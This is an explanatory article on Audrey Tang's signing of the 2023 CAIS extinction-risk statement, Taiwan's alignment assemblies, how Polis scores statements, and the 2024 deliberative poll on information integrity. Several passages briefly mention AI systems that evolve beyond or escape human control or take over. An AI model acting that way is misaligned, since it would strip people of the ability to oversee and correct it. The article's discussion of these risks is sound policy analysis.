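# Audrey Tang, the 2023 AI extinction-risk statement and Taiwan's alignment assemblies

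## Why Taiwan's digital minister signed the extinction-risk statement

Audrey Tang is a Taiwanese programmer and politician who led Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (moda) from its founding in August 2022 until May 2024. Tang was an early signatory of a one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit. Five days earlier, moda had announced that it would work with another non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), on "alignment assemblies", which gather and compare the public's views on how AI should behave and how governments should regulate it. Moda uses "alignment" to mean keeping AI in line with the public's interests, a broader sense than researchers' use of the word for making AI systems act as people intend. Tang has treated the signature and the assemblies as one undertaking.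 In an undated remark, Tang described being "quite proud" to have signed and said that reducing the risk was a job for the public, not for "a handful of experts".

Tang came to government from civic hacking, the building of software for public purposes outside the state. In 2014, protesters of the Sunflower movement occupied Taiwan's parliament over a trade agreement with China, and Tang and other volunteers supported them with digital tools. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Interview with The Der Spiegel*, Tang put public trust in the administration after the occupation at about 9%. The cabinet asked some of the volunteers to advise its members. Tang began advising at the end of 2014 and became a minister in 2016. In *Speech at LSE IDEAS*, Tang described the ministry as one of very few anywhere to combine democratic participation, the digital industries and cybersecurity. Tang also chaired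 the National Institute of Cyber Security, and their remarks on AI reflect that role.

By 2023 Taiwan had used online consultation for most of a decade. vTaiwan, a process that the civic-hacking community g0v ("gov zero") started in 2014, relies on Polis, open-source software in which people vote on one another's short statements. Polis groups participants by how they voted and highlights statements that win support in every group. The best-known case is the 2015 dispute over the ride-hailing company Uber, which Tang described in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with OpenAI*, a transcript from the spring of 2023. The organisers opened with nine statements. Three asked about the participants themselves, such as whether they drove for a living, three came from ministers who disagreed about Uber, and three summed up the public positions of Uber, the taxi union and the drivers'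 co-operatives. At first, participants quarrelled over whether Uber exploited workers and wrote some bland statements that almost nobody could reject. In later weeks they wrote more specific proposals that both camps accepted. The government took up the public's recommendations, according to TIME's 2023 profile of Tang. Tang concluded that it helps to state the most divisive claim once, agree to disagree about it, and move on to what both sides can live with.

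### The statement and the signature

The CAIS statement is a single 22-word sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quoted the preamble, in which CAIS said that people found it difficult to voice concern about the gravest risks of AI and that it wanted to "open up discussion".

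The heads of the leading AI laboratories signed the statement, though they had not signed an open letter two months earlier that called for a six-month pause in AI development. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories, along with the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and a former president of Estonia, Kersti Kaljulaid. It also notes that no leader of Meta had signed. By the day after its release, the statement had more than 370 signatories, including three from Chinese institutions, according to TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk, backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023).

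Tang seems to have signed the statement personally while in office, rather than on the government's behalf. The press release does not list Tang among the notable signatories. CAIS checked signatures by email or personal contact, which suggests that the signatories were individuals rather than governments, and Tang's own accounts are in the first person and mention no cabinet decision. The signature did not follow from existing policy either, as Tang has remarked that Taiwan's AI action plan predated generative AI and so did not consider extinction. However, Tang did not keep personal and official roles strictly apart. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Interview with OpenAI Researcher Husan Chahal*, from about October 2023, Tang cited the signature as a sign that the ministry was not avoiding the subject of extinction.

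### Tang's reasons

Tang gave the fullest explanation to the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig on 14 September 2023, in a meeting transcribed on SayIt as *Conversation with Lawrence Lessig* (2023). Tang's account begins in late March, with a personal trip to California to speak at a CIP event whose audience included people from the leading AI laboratories. Participants in a Polis survey from that time were evenly split over whether to call AI an extinction risk at all. Half thought that such talk paralysed people and raised false alarms, while the other half thought that the world was not taking safety seriously and that only a comparison with the nuclear bomb would get anything done.

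Tang handled this split much as the organisers of the Uber consultation had handled theirs, by looking for a position that both halves could accept. Tang's position was that raising the alarm might not be enough, but people had to begin somewhere. Tang told Lessig that this was why they had signed. They considered the statement necessary but not sufficient, and said it "creates a political opportunity" for investment in a "race to safety".

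Tang wanted investment mainly in people and computing power. They estimated, without giving Lessig a source, that for every researcher working on AI safety, thirty worked on making AI more capable, counting chip designers. Tang thought holding back the thirty would be "physically very difficult", so they proposed increasing the number of safety researchers thirtyfold, either by persuading the companies or by regulation. Tang gave the same answer to the campaign for a pause, telling Chahal that the people demanding one were not ignorant but angry about the gap, and that closing it would meet their complaint. Research might even go faster, provided that the laboratories were competing to align their systems first. Within a week of the Lessig meeting, the ministry had publicly adopted the language of a race. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Minister Audrey Tang Attends Global Emerging Technology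 Summit* (2023) reports that Tang urged an audience in Washington to join it.

Tang told Chahal that the statement was an "umbrella" that brought people in without setting a particular course, like the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Tang also said that the spring's conversations had "eventually culminated" in the statement, but CAIS's press release does not mention this origin. Tang gave a more modest account in January 2026, when the host of the interview programme Doom Debates (2026) asked how the signature had come about. Tang said that the drafters had made the approach, and that Tang had thought of adding climate change and had signed to let the world know that "we currently know almost nothing about the actual shape of AI risks", whereas pandemics and nuclear war are far better understood.

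The two explanations are compatible, but Tang's emphasis has shifted from money to measurement, and their estimate of the danger has changed too. In September 2023 Tang told Lessig that their "P(doom)", slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, was "high". In January 2026 they declined to give a figure, saying that nobody can yet see inside the systems well enough to calculate one. Tang still stood by the statement then, and returned to it in September 2026.

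In an undated remark, probably from 2023, Tang described the statement they had signed as comparing "the abuses of AI" with pandemics and nuclear proliferation. Tang judged those three risks to be about equal and put climate change "above them all". Tang also told Chahal that this was how they ranked the four dangers by acuteness. The statement contains neither this ranking nor the word "abuses".

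Abuse requires someone to misuse AI, such as a fraudster with a cloned voice, a state running a manipulation campaign or, at the extreme, a cult using a model to make a pathogen. Extinction might come about that way, but CAIS was also worried about systems that nobody is abusing and nobody can control. Its list of eight risks, as summarised in the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023), includes chemical weapons, personalised disinformation and synthetic minds that evolve beyond human control. A government can act against abuse with liability rules, identity checks and police work, but these would do little about a system that its own developers can't control. Ranking climate above AI is also easy to defend if the question is how much harm people already suffer, but considerably harder if the question is whether anyone survives.

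A spoken phrase is weak evidence, and Tang discussed superintelligence plainly with Lessig, but the phrase fits the way Tang usually talked. In SayIt's *Interview with French Public Radio* (2023), recorded nine days after the statement came out, the interviewer asked whether AI left to itself might endanger society. Tang replied that communities needed good open-source models they could adapt to their own norms, and did not mention extinction.

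### Nuclear weapons and cybersecurity

In 2023 Tang used two analogies for AI that lead to different policies. At The Conference, a Swedish event, on 31 August, Tang compared AI to the atomic bomb. According to the organisers' summary of *Alignment Assemblies and Collective Intelligence* (Tang, 2023), Tang said that the detonations of 1945 had opened a Pandora's box, that AI was another, and that the right response was global collective action.

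For nuclear technology, collective action has largely meant non-proliferation. In October, Tang explained the principle to James Hairston, OpenAI's head of international policy, in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Meeting with OpenAI*. Everybody may take part below a certain threshold of uranium enrichment, Tang said, but practically nobody may above it. The closest equivalent to uranium in AI is the advanced chip. Lessig pressed this idea on Tang in September, arguing that because one company designs the chips and three produce them, governments could in principle have controls built into the hardware.

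Tang thought that the nuclear remedy would buy "maybe two years". Their own laptop already ran models better than the free version of ChatGPT, because good training data can make up for a lack of computing power. Whoever trained the first superintelligence could use it to generate excellent data, and people with outdated chips could then reproduce its abilities. Tang said that realising this in December 2022 had raised their P(doom).

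Tang preferred the analogy of cybersecurity to that of non-proliferation. Security engineers assume that attackers will get in. They pay outsiders to find flaws, hold drills, report weaknesses to the maker before publishing them, and keep emergency teams ready after release. For AI, this means open red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to expose dangerous behaviour, and response teams for whatever the testers miss. Tang also wanted a neutral body through which the laboratories could share the flaws they found without revealing trade secrets. Openly released models, which would count as leaks under non-proliferation, are useful under Tang's approach because anyone can examine and correct them. When Lessig asked who should receive an imaginary ten billion dollars for safety, Tang named the cybersecurity laboratories, companies and agencies.

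Lessig objected that malicious people could use open models too. Tang answered that AI was like cryptography: "If you restrict it, only the bad people use it." This only partly answers the objection, because Tang had just argued that easy copying was what made superintelligence so dangerous. Tang added that open release made sense only if spending on safety roughly matched spending on capability, and by their own count it was nowhere near. A deeper problem is that security teams learn from breaches because the organisation survives them, whereas nobody would be left to repair the flaw that caused an extinction. Tang seems to have recognised this, and told Hairston that no institution, their own included, could yet detect an existential threat that was some years away. Tang also did not reject state control entirely, and with Lessig favoured a nationalised supercomputing cluster, on the scale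 of the Manhattan Project, as an alternative in case the laboratories defected.

### The objections of 2023

Critics attacked the statement on the day it appeared. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, argued that it drew attention to long-term risks and away from demonstrable ones such as propaganda and bias. He quoted the computational linguist Emily Bender, who wanted people to worry about the harm corporations were doing in the name of AI rather than about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Meyer also argued that company heads would like the text because it made their technology sound powerful and committed them to nothing. The Los Angeles Times reported that the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz suspected the campaign might be linked to the executives' calls for regulation. Facebook and other social media companies had earlier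 asked for rules and then gained a say in how legislators wrote them. The newspaper also recalled a March column in which Brian Merchant called apocalyptic talk a marketing strategy for someone in Altman's position.

Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, answered the complaint about distraction in the press release. He argued that governments and companies were already dealing with malicious use and misinformation and needed to confront the threat to human existence too, and that the public had not thought about pandemics before COVID-19 either. Meyer reported his reply to the complaint about vagueness. Hendrycks said a longer text would have buried the message and given people small details to object to, and he hoped the statement would prompt thought about policy. CAIS said less about the suspicion of self-interest, and did not immediately respond when the Los Angeles Times asked who funded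 it.

The marketing objection mostly does not apply to Tang, who had no AI product to sell. But Tang's ministry was responsible for promoting digital industries, and Tang would have sent the ten billion dollars to cybersecurity bodies, including the sort of institute that Tang chaired. More important, a company gains from having a minister's name on its list, whatever the minister's motives. Tang knew that the laboratories valued this kind of association, and told Lessig that OpenAI and Anthropic took part in the assemblies partly for "an air of democratic legitimacy", adding that this might be a bit of an abuse of the word.

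There is little sign that concern about extinction distracted Tang from present harms, though the worry is fair for any minister, whose time and budget are limited. Tang said that by September 2023 Taiwan had a law making a platform liable for a victim's losses if it left a fake investment advertisement up after a warning. Tang also mentioned legislation on intimate images and on deepfakes of election candidates. If anything, one could complain that very little of what the ministry did was specific to extinction.

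The remaining objection is that the statement is vague, and it applies more to a minister than to a professor. A scientist can do little more than sign a statement that proposes no policy. Tang had a ministry, a budget and a seat in the cabinet, but when Lessig asked what regulation would force the companies to spend as much on safety as on capability, Tang said they did not know, and that it was supposedly a matter for the UN Security Council.

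## The 2023 alignment assemblies: method and results

Divya Siddarth, formerly of Microsoft, and Saffron Huang, formerly of Google DeepMind, launched CIP in August 2022 (Ministry of Digital Affairs, 2023). They objected that very few people were deciding questions about AI that would affect everyone, such as when to release a model and how much risk to accept. They did not claim to know how the public should take part. *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* (Andresen, 2023) reports that they meant to find out by running the alignment assemblies as pilots, each with a different method.

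The first pilot took place in March 2023, alongside the White House's Summit for Democracy. According to the roadmap in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies*, its question was what policymakers around the world thought generative AI would do to democracy. Tang led a session there and later described the outcome in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Committee on Generative AI*. Participants voted through Polis and agreed more than they disagreed. All sides accepted deepfakes and disinformation around elections as short-term risks. This was probably the survey whose participants, as Tang told Lessig, split evenly over calling AI an extinction risk. If so, the search for common ground led away from the topic of extinction risk at the first assembly.

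The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) ran two more pilots that year with AI companies, using representative samples of American adults. For OpenAI, 1,000 people ranked 136 statements about making AI safe. CIP's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization Alignment Assembly Report* (2023) lists overreliance on systems that people do not understand as participants' top concern. For Anthropic, 1,002 people submitted 1,127 statements on how a chatbot should behave, of which 275 remained after moderation, and cast 38,252 votes. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, turned the best-supported statements into a "constitution", a list of written principles for training a model. About half of its ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The resulting model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested than one trained on Anthropic's principles, and did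 equally well at language and mathematics.

When moda joined the project in May, it planned a public dialogue from July through the Ideathon, a Taiwanese competition for ideas, followed by workshops in August. CIP gave the Taiwanese pilot the question of how the Ideathon, and government policy more broadly, should respond to generative AI. The competition came first because its organisers wanted advice on revising the entry rules now that people could generate their entries with AI. CIP promised in its roadmap that the results would directly structure the Ideathon and enter policy over the following year.

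### How Polis scores a statement

Polis starts from a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Each cell records whether that person agreed, disagreed or passed. Hardly anyone votes on every statement, so many cells are empty. Polis fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement, as *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) explains.

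Votes on 126 statements place each participant at a point in a 126-dimensional space, which can't be drawn. Polis therefore uses principal component analysis, a standard technique, to find the flat plane closest to all the points. Each participant's position on that plane is shown as a dot on a two-dimensional map, where people who voted alike appear near one another. The axes have no fixed meaning and depend on what divided the voters most.

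The k-means algorithm then sorts the dots into groups. It places a chosen number of centres on the map, assigns each dot to the nearest centre, and moves the centres to shorten the distances. According to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025), Polis uses 100 small clusters for its live display, then tries two to five larger groups and keeps the number that gives the clearest separation.

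The last step is to score each statement by how well it does in every group. The formula comes from the Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, published by the non-profit behind Polis. For each group, Polis takes the number of agrees plus one and divides it by the number of votes plus two. It then multiplies the results for all the groups:

score = (agrees₁ + 1)/(votes₁ + 2) × (agrees₂ + 1)/(votes₂ + 2) × …

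Because of the added one and two, a group with no votes scores one half, and a handful of votes cannot produce a perfect score. A pass counts as a vote, so it lowers the score.

Suppose that 100 people vote on statements X and Y, and that Polis has sorted them into groups of 80 and 20.

| Statement | Agrees in the group of 80 | Agrees in the group of 20 | Overall agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
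| X | 72 | 4 | 76% | 73/82 × 5/22 ≈ 0.20 |
| Y | 56 | 14 | 70% | 57/82 × 15/22 ≈ 0.47 |

X would win an ordinary vote, but Polis ranks Y far higher because 70% of each group accepts Y, while only a fifth of the smaller group accepts X. The Polis developers designed the ranking so that a small group united against a statement can keep it from the top, however popular it is elsewhere.

The ranking therefore depends on how the algorithm divides participants into groups. If it had treated the same 100 people as a single group, X would have scored about 0.75 and Y about 0.70, reversing their order. The score also depends on the number of groups. A statement that 80% of every group agrees with scores roughly 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five. Polis found five groups in a separate vTaiwan consultation on AI regulation. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that the score can vary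 a good deal with the grouping. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* adds that principal component analysis was not designed for yes-or-no data, and that k-means is not obviously a sound way to find the groups that matter in a deliberation.

Better clustering would not solve two further problems. A statement can score well because it is too bland for anyone to reject, as happened early in the Uber consultation. And the score protects a minority among the voters but not people who never voted.

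### The online vote

By 1 August 2023, when the organisers stopped counting so they could design the workshops, 403 people had cast 8,591 votes on 126 statements. These figures come from *moda 官網 CIP 資訊*, the Chinese draft of the Ministry of Digital Affairs' report. The published English version, *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops*, mistranslates the total of 126 statements as an average of 126 arguments proposed by each voter.

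The average voter judged about 21 statements, leaving about 83% of the table of votes empty. Polis placed 260 of the voters in three groups. Even if all the recorded votes had come from those 260 people, Polis would have had to fill nearly three-quarters of their cells with averages, so the boundaries between the groups deserve little weight. The organisers described group A as valuing contact between people and expecting AI to change some things, group B as fairly neutral, and group C as optimistic about AI tools. They found no serious conflict between the groups, and concluded that the majority welcomed generative AI but wanted controls on some of its uses.

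Some of the agreement was specific enough to act on. Of the people who voted on each statement, 95% agreed that AI-generated content should label its sources, 92% that public servants should be trained before using AI at work, and 92% that final judgement should remain with humans. Other popular statements would commit a government to very little. For example, 94% agreed that people should use AI with a positive attitude and learn to use it well together.

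Voters were more divided on whether the government's use of AI was trustworthy. 36% agreed and 35% disagreed, but only 48 people voted, so the gap is less than one person. (The English page misprints the 35% as 5%.) Voters also split, 42% to 36%, on whether AI would take the world from a "post-truth" era into one with no truth at all. They agreed, 60% to 20%, that things made by humans are more meaningful than things made by AI, though the English page reverses the meaning of this statement.

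The ministry's tables give plain percentages rather than Polis scores, and the number of votes behind them varies widely. One statement in the consensus table has 100% agreement from 27 people, while others in the report drew more than 180 votes. The figures are a reasonable guide to what interested volunteers thought worth discussing, which is how the organisers used them, but they are poor evidence of public opinion in Taiwan.

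Moda also gave the data to the AI Objectives Institute, whose software Talk to the City turns a consultation into an interactive map. A language model extracts arguments from what people wrote or said, the software groups arguments with similar meanings, and the model writes a label for each group. Readers can go from a label back to the original words. In an experimental version, they can also question a chatbot that answers on behalf of a whole group, which Tang described as talking to the participants' "avatar". In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with AI Objectives Institute*, however, Deger Turan of the institute said the chatbot would "not necessarily" and "probably not" represent the community accurately.

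### The workshops in Taipei and Tainan

A centre at National Chengchi University ran the workshops for the ministry, in Taipei on 26 August and in Tainan on 2 September. Together they drew 95 participants. The organisers chose six topics from the statements that had divided the online voters, along with news and international trends:

- the government's own use of AI
- regulation and supervision
- telling reliable information from false
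- open data
- intellectual property
- effects on education and human thinking

Each day began with a short play. In one scene, an office worker enters a photo competition with an AI-generated image, and a judge finds that parts of it came from other people's work. In another, a schoolboy shares a program for altering photographs, and a classmate uses it to make a picture of him crying, which spreads around the school. Participants then sat at six tables, one for each topic. Experts joined the table closest to their field, and the organisers assigned volunteers to tables at random.

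In the first round, facilitators asked how AI would benefit and harm individuals, affected communities, society and the state. In the second, each table proposed responses under the headings of laws, government programmes and competitions. The discussion of competitions returned to the Ideathon.

The Taipei participants asked whether workers or employers would gain from the labour that AI saved. They recommended regular public hearings, more workshops, official guidance on tracing the sources of AI output, and review committees inside companies. Most groups wanted data to be traceable, and some also wanted personal details removed and a way to opt out. Participants would let AI act as a coach or competition judge if humans still made some of the decisions.

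Tainan's participants put more weight on upgrading industry and on clear national rules. They strongly recommended mandatory labeling of AI-generated work, with checks by the government or a network of volunteers, and wanted AI literacy courses. Participants at most Taipei tables saw no need for competitions to have separate AI and non-AI categories as long as entrants disclosed how they had used AI, whereas those in Tainan wanted categories based on the proportion of AI in the work.

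Tang has said that the two cities had "very different expectations about the AI's role in the community". The recommendations do differ, but participants in both cities wanted traceability and education. Small groups of volunteers and invited experts also cannot show how the cities as a whole differ.

The six topics did not include extinction or loss of control, though Tang had signed the CAIS statement only three months earlier. The organisers set the agenda, so the omission does not show that participants were unconcerned. In the OpenAI pilot, which did include such risks, statements about "advanced AI", including systems that take over, ranked sixth of fifteen categories on average. But CIP had written 92 of the 136 statements, so its choices may have helped put the subject before the public.

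Yen-Lin Huang, who worked on the Taiwanese project, connected the assemblies to the CAIS statement, quoting it in full in a talk about them, *Democratizing AI* (Huang, 2023). Huang concluded that democracies should adopt language models early to find their own weak points before autocracies got ahead. This argument concerns rivalry between states and does not cover what to do about a system that nobody can control.

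### What the organisers conceded

The organisers reported that most participants were Ideathon entrants who volunteered, and the rest were invited experts. More than 60% worked in digital technology or design, about 61% were men, and roughly 40% were aged between 18 and 29. About 17% came from government. The organisers argued that this mix suited a discussion partly about the Ideathon's rules, but suggested that future events pay more attention to representation. Moda did so in March 2024 by recruiting a random sample for its next assembly.

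They also doubted how much some participants could contribute. Volunteers did not always understand their assigned topic, and their remarks ranged from the expert to the imaginary. The report concludes that addressing the problems raised by AI requires people with real experience of using or training it, and recommends narrower topics for particular occupations. This conclusion is awkward for a project meant to let everybody decide the direction of AI. The problem may lie more with the format than with the public, since the organisers covered six broad subjects in a single day.

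They wrote that a lively discussion did not guarantee any effect on policy, because only the responsible agencies could carry out the recommendations and participants rarely had the energy to check whether the agencies did. But elsewhere the same report calls the participants' views "sufficient to serve as the legitimate foundation and primary reference for national governance". The evidence does not support that, because 95 self-selected or invited people can supply ideas and expose disagreements but cannot claim to represent a country of 23 million.

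### Did the workshops write a constitution for AI?

Tang has made a bigger claim, that the workshops shaped the behaviour of TAIDE (Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine), an AI model that Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council began developing in early 2023. *TAIDE has achieved success in one year* (2024), from the national supercomputing centre, NCHC, describes versions built on Meta's openly released Llama 2. Taiwan had a political reason to want its own model. Yen-Lin Huang recalled that Academia Sinica, the national research academy, had withdrawn a model because it sometimes gave answers favouring China, having been built on a model made for Simplified Chinese.

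Tang had in mind Anthropic's constitutional AI, in which developers write principles such as "choose the response that is most respectful", a model compares possible answers against them, and training favours the answers that fit better. Tang said that a workshop's transcript could supply the principles, so that the model "behaves exactly the way the workshop's participants agreed that it should behave".

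Tang's accounts of how far this had gone vary. At the time of the workshops, the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Moda Holds Deliberative Workshops to Discuss Development and Ethical Issues* reported Tang as saying the discussions would be used to adjust the language model. Tang later told the AI Objectives Institute that staff were doing this, using transcripts of the workshop videos. In 2024 Tang said the process had "co-created" constitutional documents for TAIDE's training, and that anyone could already download the pilot model. In a later speech Tang called TAIDE "collectively tuned by the Taiwanese people".

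The published record does not confirm this. The ministry's report on the workshops contains recommendations but no constitution. The TAIDE model card, which documents the 7-billion-parameter version, lists training data that includes court rulings, news archives and dictionaries. It also describes 128,000 pairs of prompts and responses used for fine-tuning, the later stage that teaches a model how to answer. Llama 2 models generated these pairs, some of them on "Taiwanese values". The card does not mention the workshops, the Polis data or a constitution. The pairs on values might have included workshop material, or the developers might have used it in another version, but Tang's statements are the only evidence that it was used.

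Most of the material also probably could not have served as a constitution. In the Anthropic pilot, Huang and colleagues discarded statements such as "The AI should report illegal activity", because a principle for choosing between answers could not make a model do that. The same test would exclude statements about public hearings, company review committees and competition categories. A few of the Taiwanese statements, such as the one on labelling sources, would pass.

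Taiwan also has no result comparable to Anthropic's. Huang and colleagues published their constitution and trained two models that differed only in the principles used, so they could attribute the difference in bias to the public's input. But even they had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution. TAIDE's model card gives scores on 500 questions about writing articles and letters, summarising and translating, none of which tests whether the model behaves as the people in Taipei and Tainan wanted.

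## The 2024 national assembly and its effect on law

Moda's next assembly, held online on 23 March 2024, was a deliberative poll, in which a random sample of people answer a survey before and after reading balanced material and discussing it in small groups. Its subject was "information integrity", or whether people can rely on what they see online now that AI can forge text, voices and faces. National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University in Taiwan ran the event with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab.

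Shortly before leaving office in May, Tang explained the assembly's subject and method to a group of British civil servants and consultants in a call transcribed on archive.tw. The subject came from the March 2023 pilot. Tang said delegates there had largely agreed that a society unable to coordinate could not deal with any later danger, so information integrity had to come first whether or not people feared catastrophe.

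The organisers of the 2023 workshops had recommended better representation, but Tang's reasons for using a random sample were mostly political. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that two weeks before the poll, an opposition legislator told Tang in committee that moda had failed to curb fraud. Cases had risen from 29,500 in 2022 to about 38,000 in 2023, which Tang attributed to generative AI. Legislators also asked whether the public trusted moda to hold Facebook and TikTok to account, and volunteers could not have represented the country's view on that question. Tang told the British visitors that a statistically representative group gave legislators and other ministers "a certain confidence" in the result.

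Tang also thought the subject suited a quick poll rather than an open-ended workshop, which is useful when few people understand a problem. Most people in Taiwan had already encountered an online scam, and legislators knew about impersonation because scammers impersonated them. Tang estimated that the poll cost only a couple of thousand US dollars.

### How the poll worked

The Ministry of Digital Affairs sent 200,000 text messages from 111, the short number reserved for government messages, to random phone numbers and received 1,760 valid replies. According to the ministry's *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, the organisers then selected participants to match the population by gender, age and region. They also planned to recruit about 50 digital professionals separately, through companies and social networks, so some participants were probably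 not drawn at random.

Moda gives the attendance as 447, as does the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, but Moda's survey statistics cover 436 people. The ministry does not explain the difference, but 436 may be the number of people who completed both questionnaires.

Seven experts advised on a handbook that gave participants the arguments for and against each proposal. On the day, participants watched two short videos and split into 44 groups of about ten people. Twelve of the groups were made up of digital practitioners. Stanford's software ran the discussions without a human chair. It displayed the agenda, timed the speakers, prompted quiet members to talk and transcribed the conversation. The groups then asked a panel of experts the questions they thought most important.

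One of the four topics was whether platforms should regulate themselves or the government should supervise them more closely. The other three were about how platforms should use AI to analyse threats, help users and raise standards. Participants rated each proposal from 0 to 10 before and after the event, and moda counted a score of 6 or more as agreement.

### What changed after discussion

Moda published the level of agreement after discussion and the change, from which one can work out the level before.

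| Proposal or attitude | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms should bear primary responsibility | 88.5% | 85.3% | −3.2 |
| The government should bear primary responsibility | 87.2% | 86.2% | −1.0 |
| Heavy fines for platforms whose use of AI harms information integrity | 89.9% | 85.5% | −4.4 |
| Suspension of AI systems that break the standards, until corrected | 90.4% | 83.5% | −6.9 |
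| Users must label AI-generated content | 92.2% | 89.7% | −2.5 |
| Platforms must disclose their algorithms | 83.1% | 55.6% | −27.5 |
| Trust in moda | 59.0% | 68.2% | +9.2 |

Participants agreed with almost all the proposals before the discussion, and support for most of them fell slightly afterward. A proposal that platforms should detect AI-generated content was one of the few exceptions, gaining 2.6 points to reach about 89%. Tang later cited support of more than 85%, which was accurate for several proposals, but the discussion had not produced that consensus.

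The poll also did not settle who should be in charge. Moda asked about platforms and the government separately, and the percentages imply that at least 71% of participants held both primarily responsible. In one summary, the ministry mentioned only the result for platforms and presented it as support for self-regulation.

The participants' change of mind about algorithms is the most interesting result, because an ordinary opinion poll would have missed it. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (moda) does not explain the change. Participants may have heard that disclosure would help scammers get round the filters or would expose trade secrets. The ministry's announcement, *The moda hosts online citizens’ deliberative assembly for utilizing AI*, does not list the change among the outcomes, which are much more general, for example that the public should take part in making AI rules and that platforms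 should help people tell reliable information from false.

The share of participants who expected AI to benefit their personal lives rose by 14.6 points to 72.2%, while the share who saw a negative effect on daily life rose by 18.8 points to 34.9%. Participants' average score on a short quiz also rose, from 3.5 to 4.0 correct answers.

The same people answered the poll before and after the event, so it can show that opinions changed but not why, because moda reports no control group of similar people who did not attend. The handbook, the experts, the discussion or answering the questions a second time could each have changed their answers. The rise in trust is especially hard to interpret because participants had just spent an afternoon at an event that moda organised. Moda also compared the averages with a standard statistical test but did not publish the results, so a change of two or three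 points may be due to chance. The fall in support for disclosing algorithms, equivalent to a net loss of about 120 supporters among 436 people, is too large to be chance.

The poll is better evidence of public opinion than the views of the 95 volunteers and invited experts of 2023, but it did not represent Taiwan's population. Fewer than 1% of the messages led to a valid reply, or about 1% of the 170,000 that Tang said were delivered. About 88% of participants had at least a college education. Some 93% needed a computer or the internet for work, although the organisers had aimed for about 54%. Moda weighted the answers by gender, age and region but not by education, so the weighting could not correct for these imbalances.

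Tang said the sampling was at least as rigorous as a conventional poll's and argued that the relevant public for this subject was online. But Tang also said that internet use was in the high nineties per cent, so being online does not explain why only 12% of participants had ended their education at secondary school.

### The evaluation centre and the companies

Moda had opened its AI Product and System Evaluation Center on 6 December 2023, more than three months before the poll. The centre was to set tests that private laboratories would later apply to AI models. Its criteria came mainly from American, European and international standards, but the meaning of some, such as fairness or integrity, depends on the society. Tang wanted assemblies to define these terms. In the poll, 87.9% of participants agreed that the centre should also test for information integrity, but the result did not give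 laboratories a usable definition of the term.

On 17 April, Tang took the results to Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' transcript, *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*, records requests that companies clearly mark AI output and cite its sources, suspend users who persistently post deceptive content, and attach watermarks or signatures to AI-generated media.

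The companies mostly described what they were already doing. Google had launched a labelling tool for YouTube the month before but could not say when it would start penalising people who failed to use it. OpenAI attached metadata to its images, but its representative, Teddy Lee, admitted that taking a screenshot would remove it. Max Chen of Meta objected that AI-generated content was not necessarily harmful and said Meta judged all content by the same rules. Tang said they were not speaking as a regulator, though moda had become the regulator of large advertising platforms that week.

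Tang then asked the companies to let the centre test new models shortly before release. OpenAI was willing to offer access through its programme for outside researchers. Meta's main models were open for anyone to test, and Chen promised only to pass the centre's standards on to Meta's chatbot team. Google preferred to supply documentation, citing trade secrets and privacy. When Tang explained that moda wanted to send questions to the model, not take a copy of it, Google's representative agreed to ask her colleagues. Microsoft declined to comment because it licensed its models from OpenAI.

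The Ministry of Digital Affairs later reported that all the companies were positive about evaluation and that Meta and OpenAI had given preliminary agreement. Calling Google's answer positive is generous, and no company accepted a binding duty. Still, the meeting gave the ministry a public record of what each company had said.

### What the assembly added to the anti-fraud law

Tang told the British visitors that the assembly's three main suggestions had entered the draft of the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act. Tang said the drafters had worked by reading what participants said on the Stanford platform.

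The dates allow for this. The Cabinet convened the Ministry of Digital Affairs (moda) and other agencies in early April to work on the draft, according to an opinion article in the Taipei Times (2024). In late April, moda's internal report *本部各單位業務報告書面資料* (2024) recorded that the ministries had finished their talks and expected to submit the bill by the end of the month. *Legislature passes fraud prevention bill third reading* (Chung, 2024) reports that the Cabinet approved the bill on 9 May and the legislature passed it on 12 July.

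But the government had been working on fraud for years. *政府防制電信網路詐欺之對策與檢討*, a report by the Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, lists two earlier national programmes and amendments to five laws. Two weeks before the poll, Tang had told legislators about the planned transfer of authority over advertising platforms to Moda, so that authority did not come from the poll either.

The closest match between the poll and the Act concerns deepfakes. *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, a guide by the law firm Winkler Partners, lists advertisements showing a person's AI-generated likeness among those covered by the Act's disclosure rules. Participants had wanted labels on AI-generated content in general, so the rule is much narrower than they supported. Their support for heavy fines also fits the bill, under which a platform that ignored an order to remove an advertisement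 would be fined between NT$2.5 million and NT$25 million, according to the Taipei Times (2024). Moda's own report describes the results as corresponding to the draft, a weaker claim about cause and effect than Tang's.

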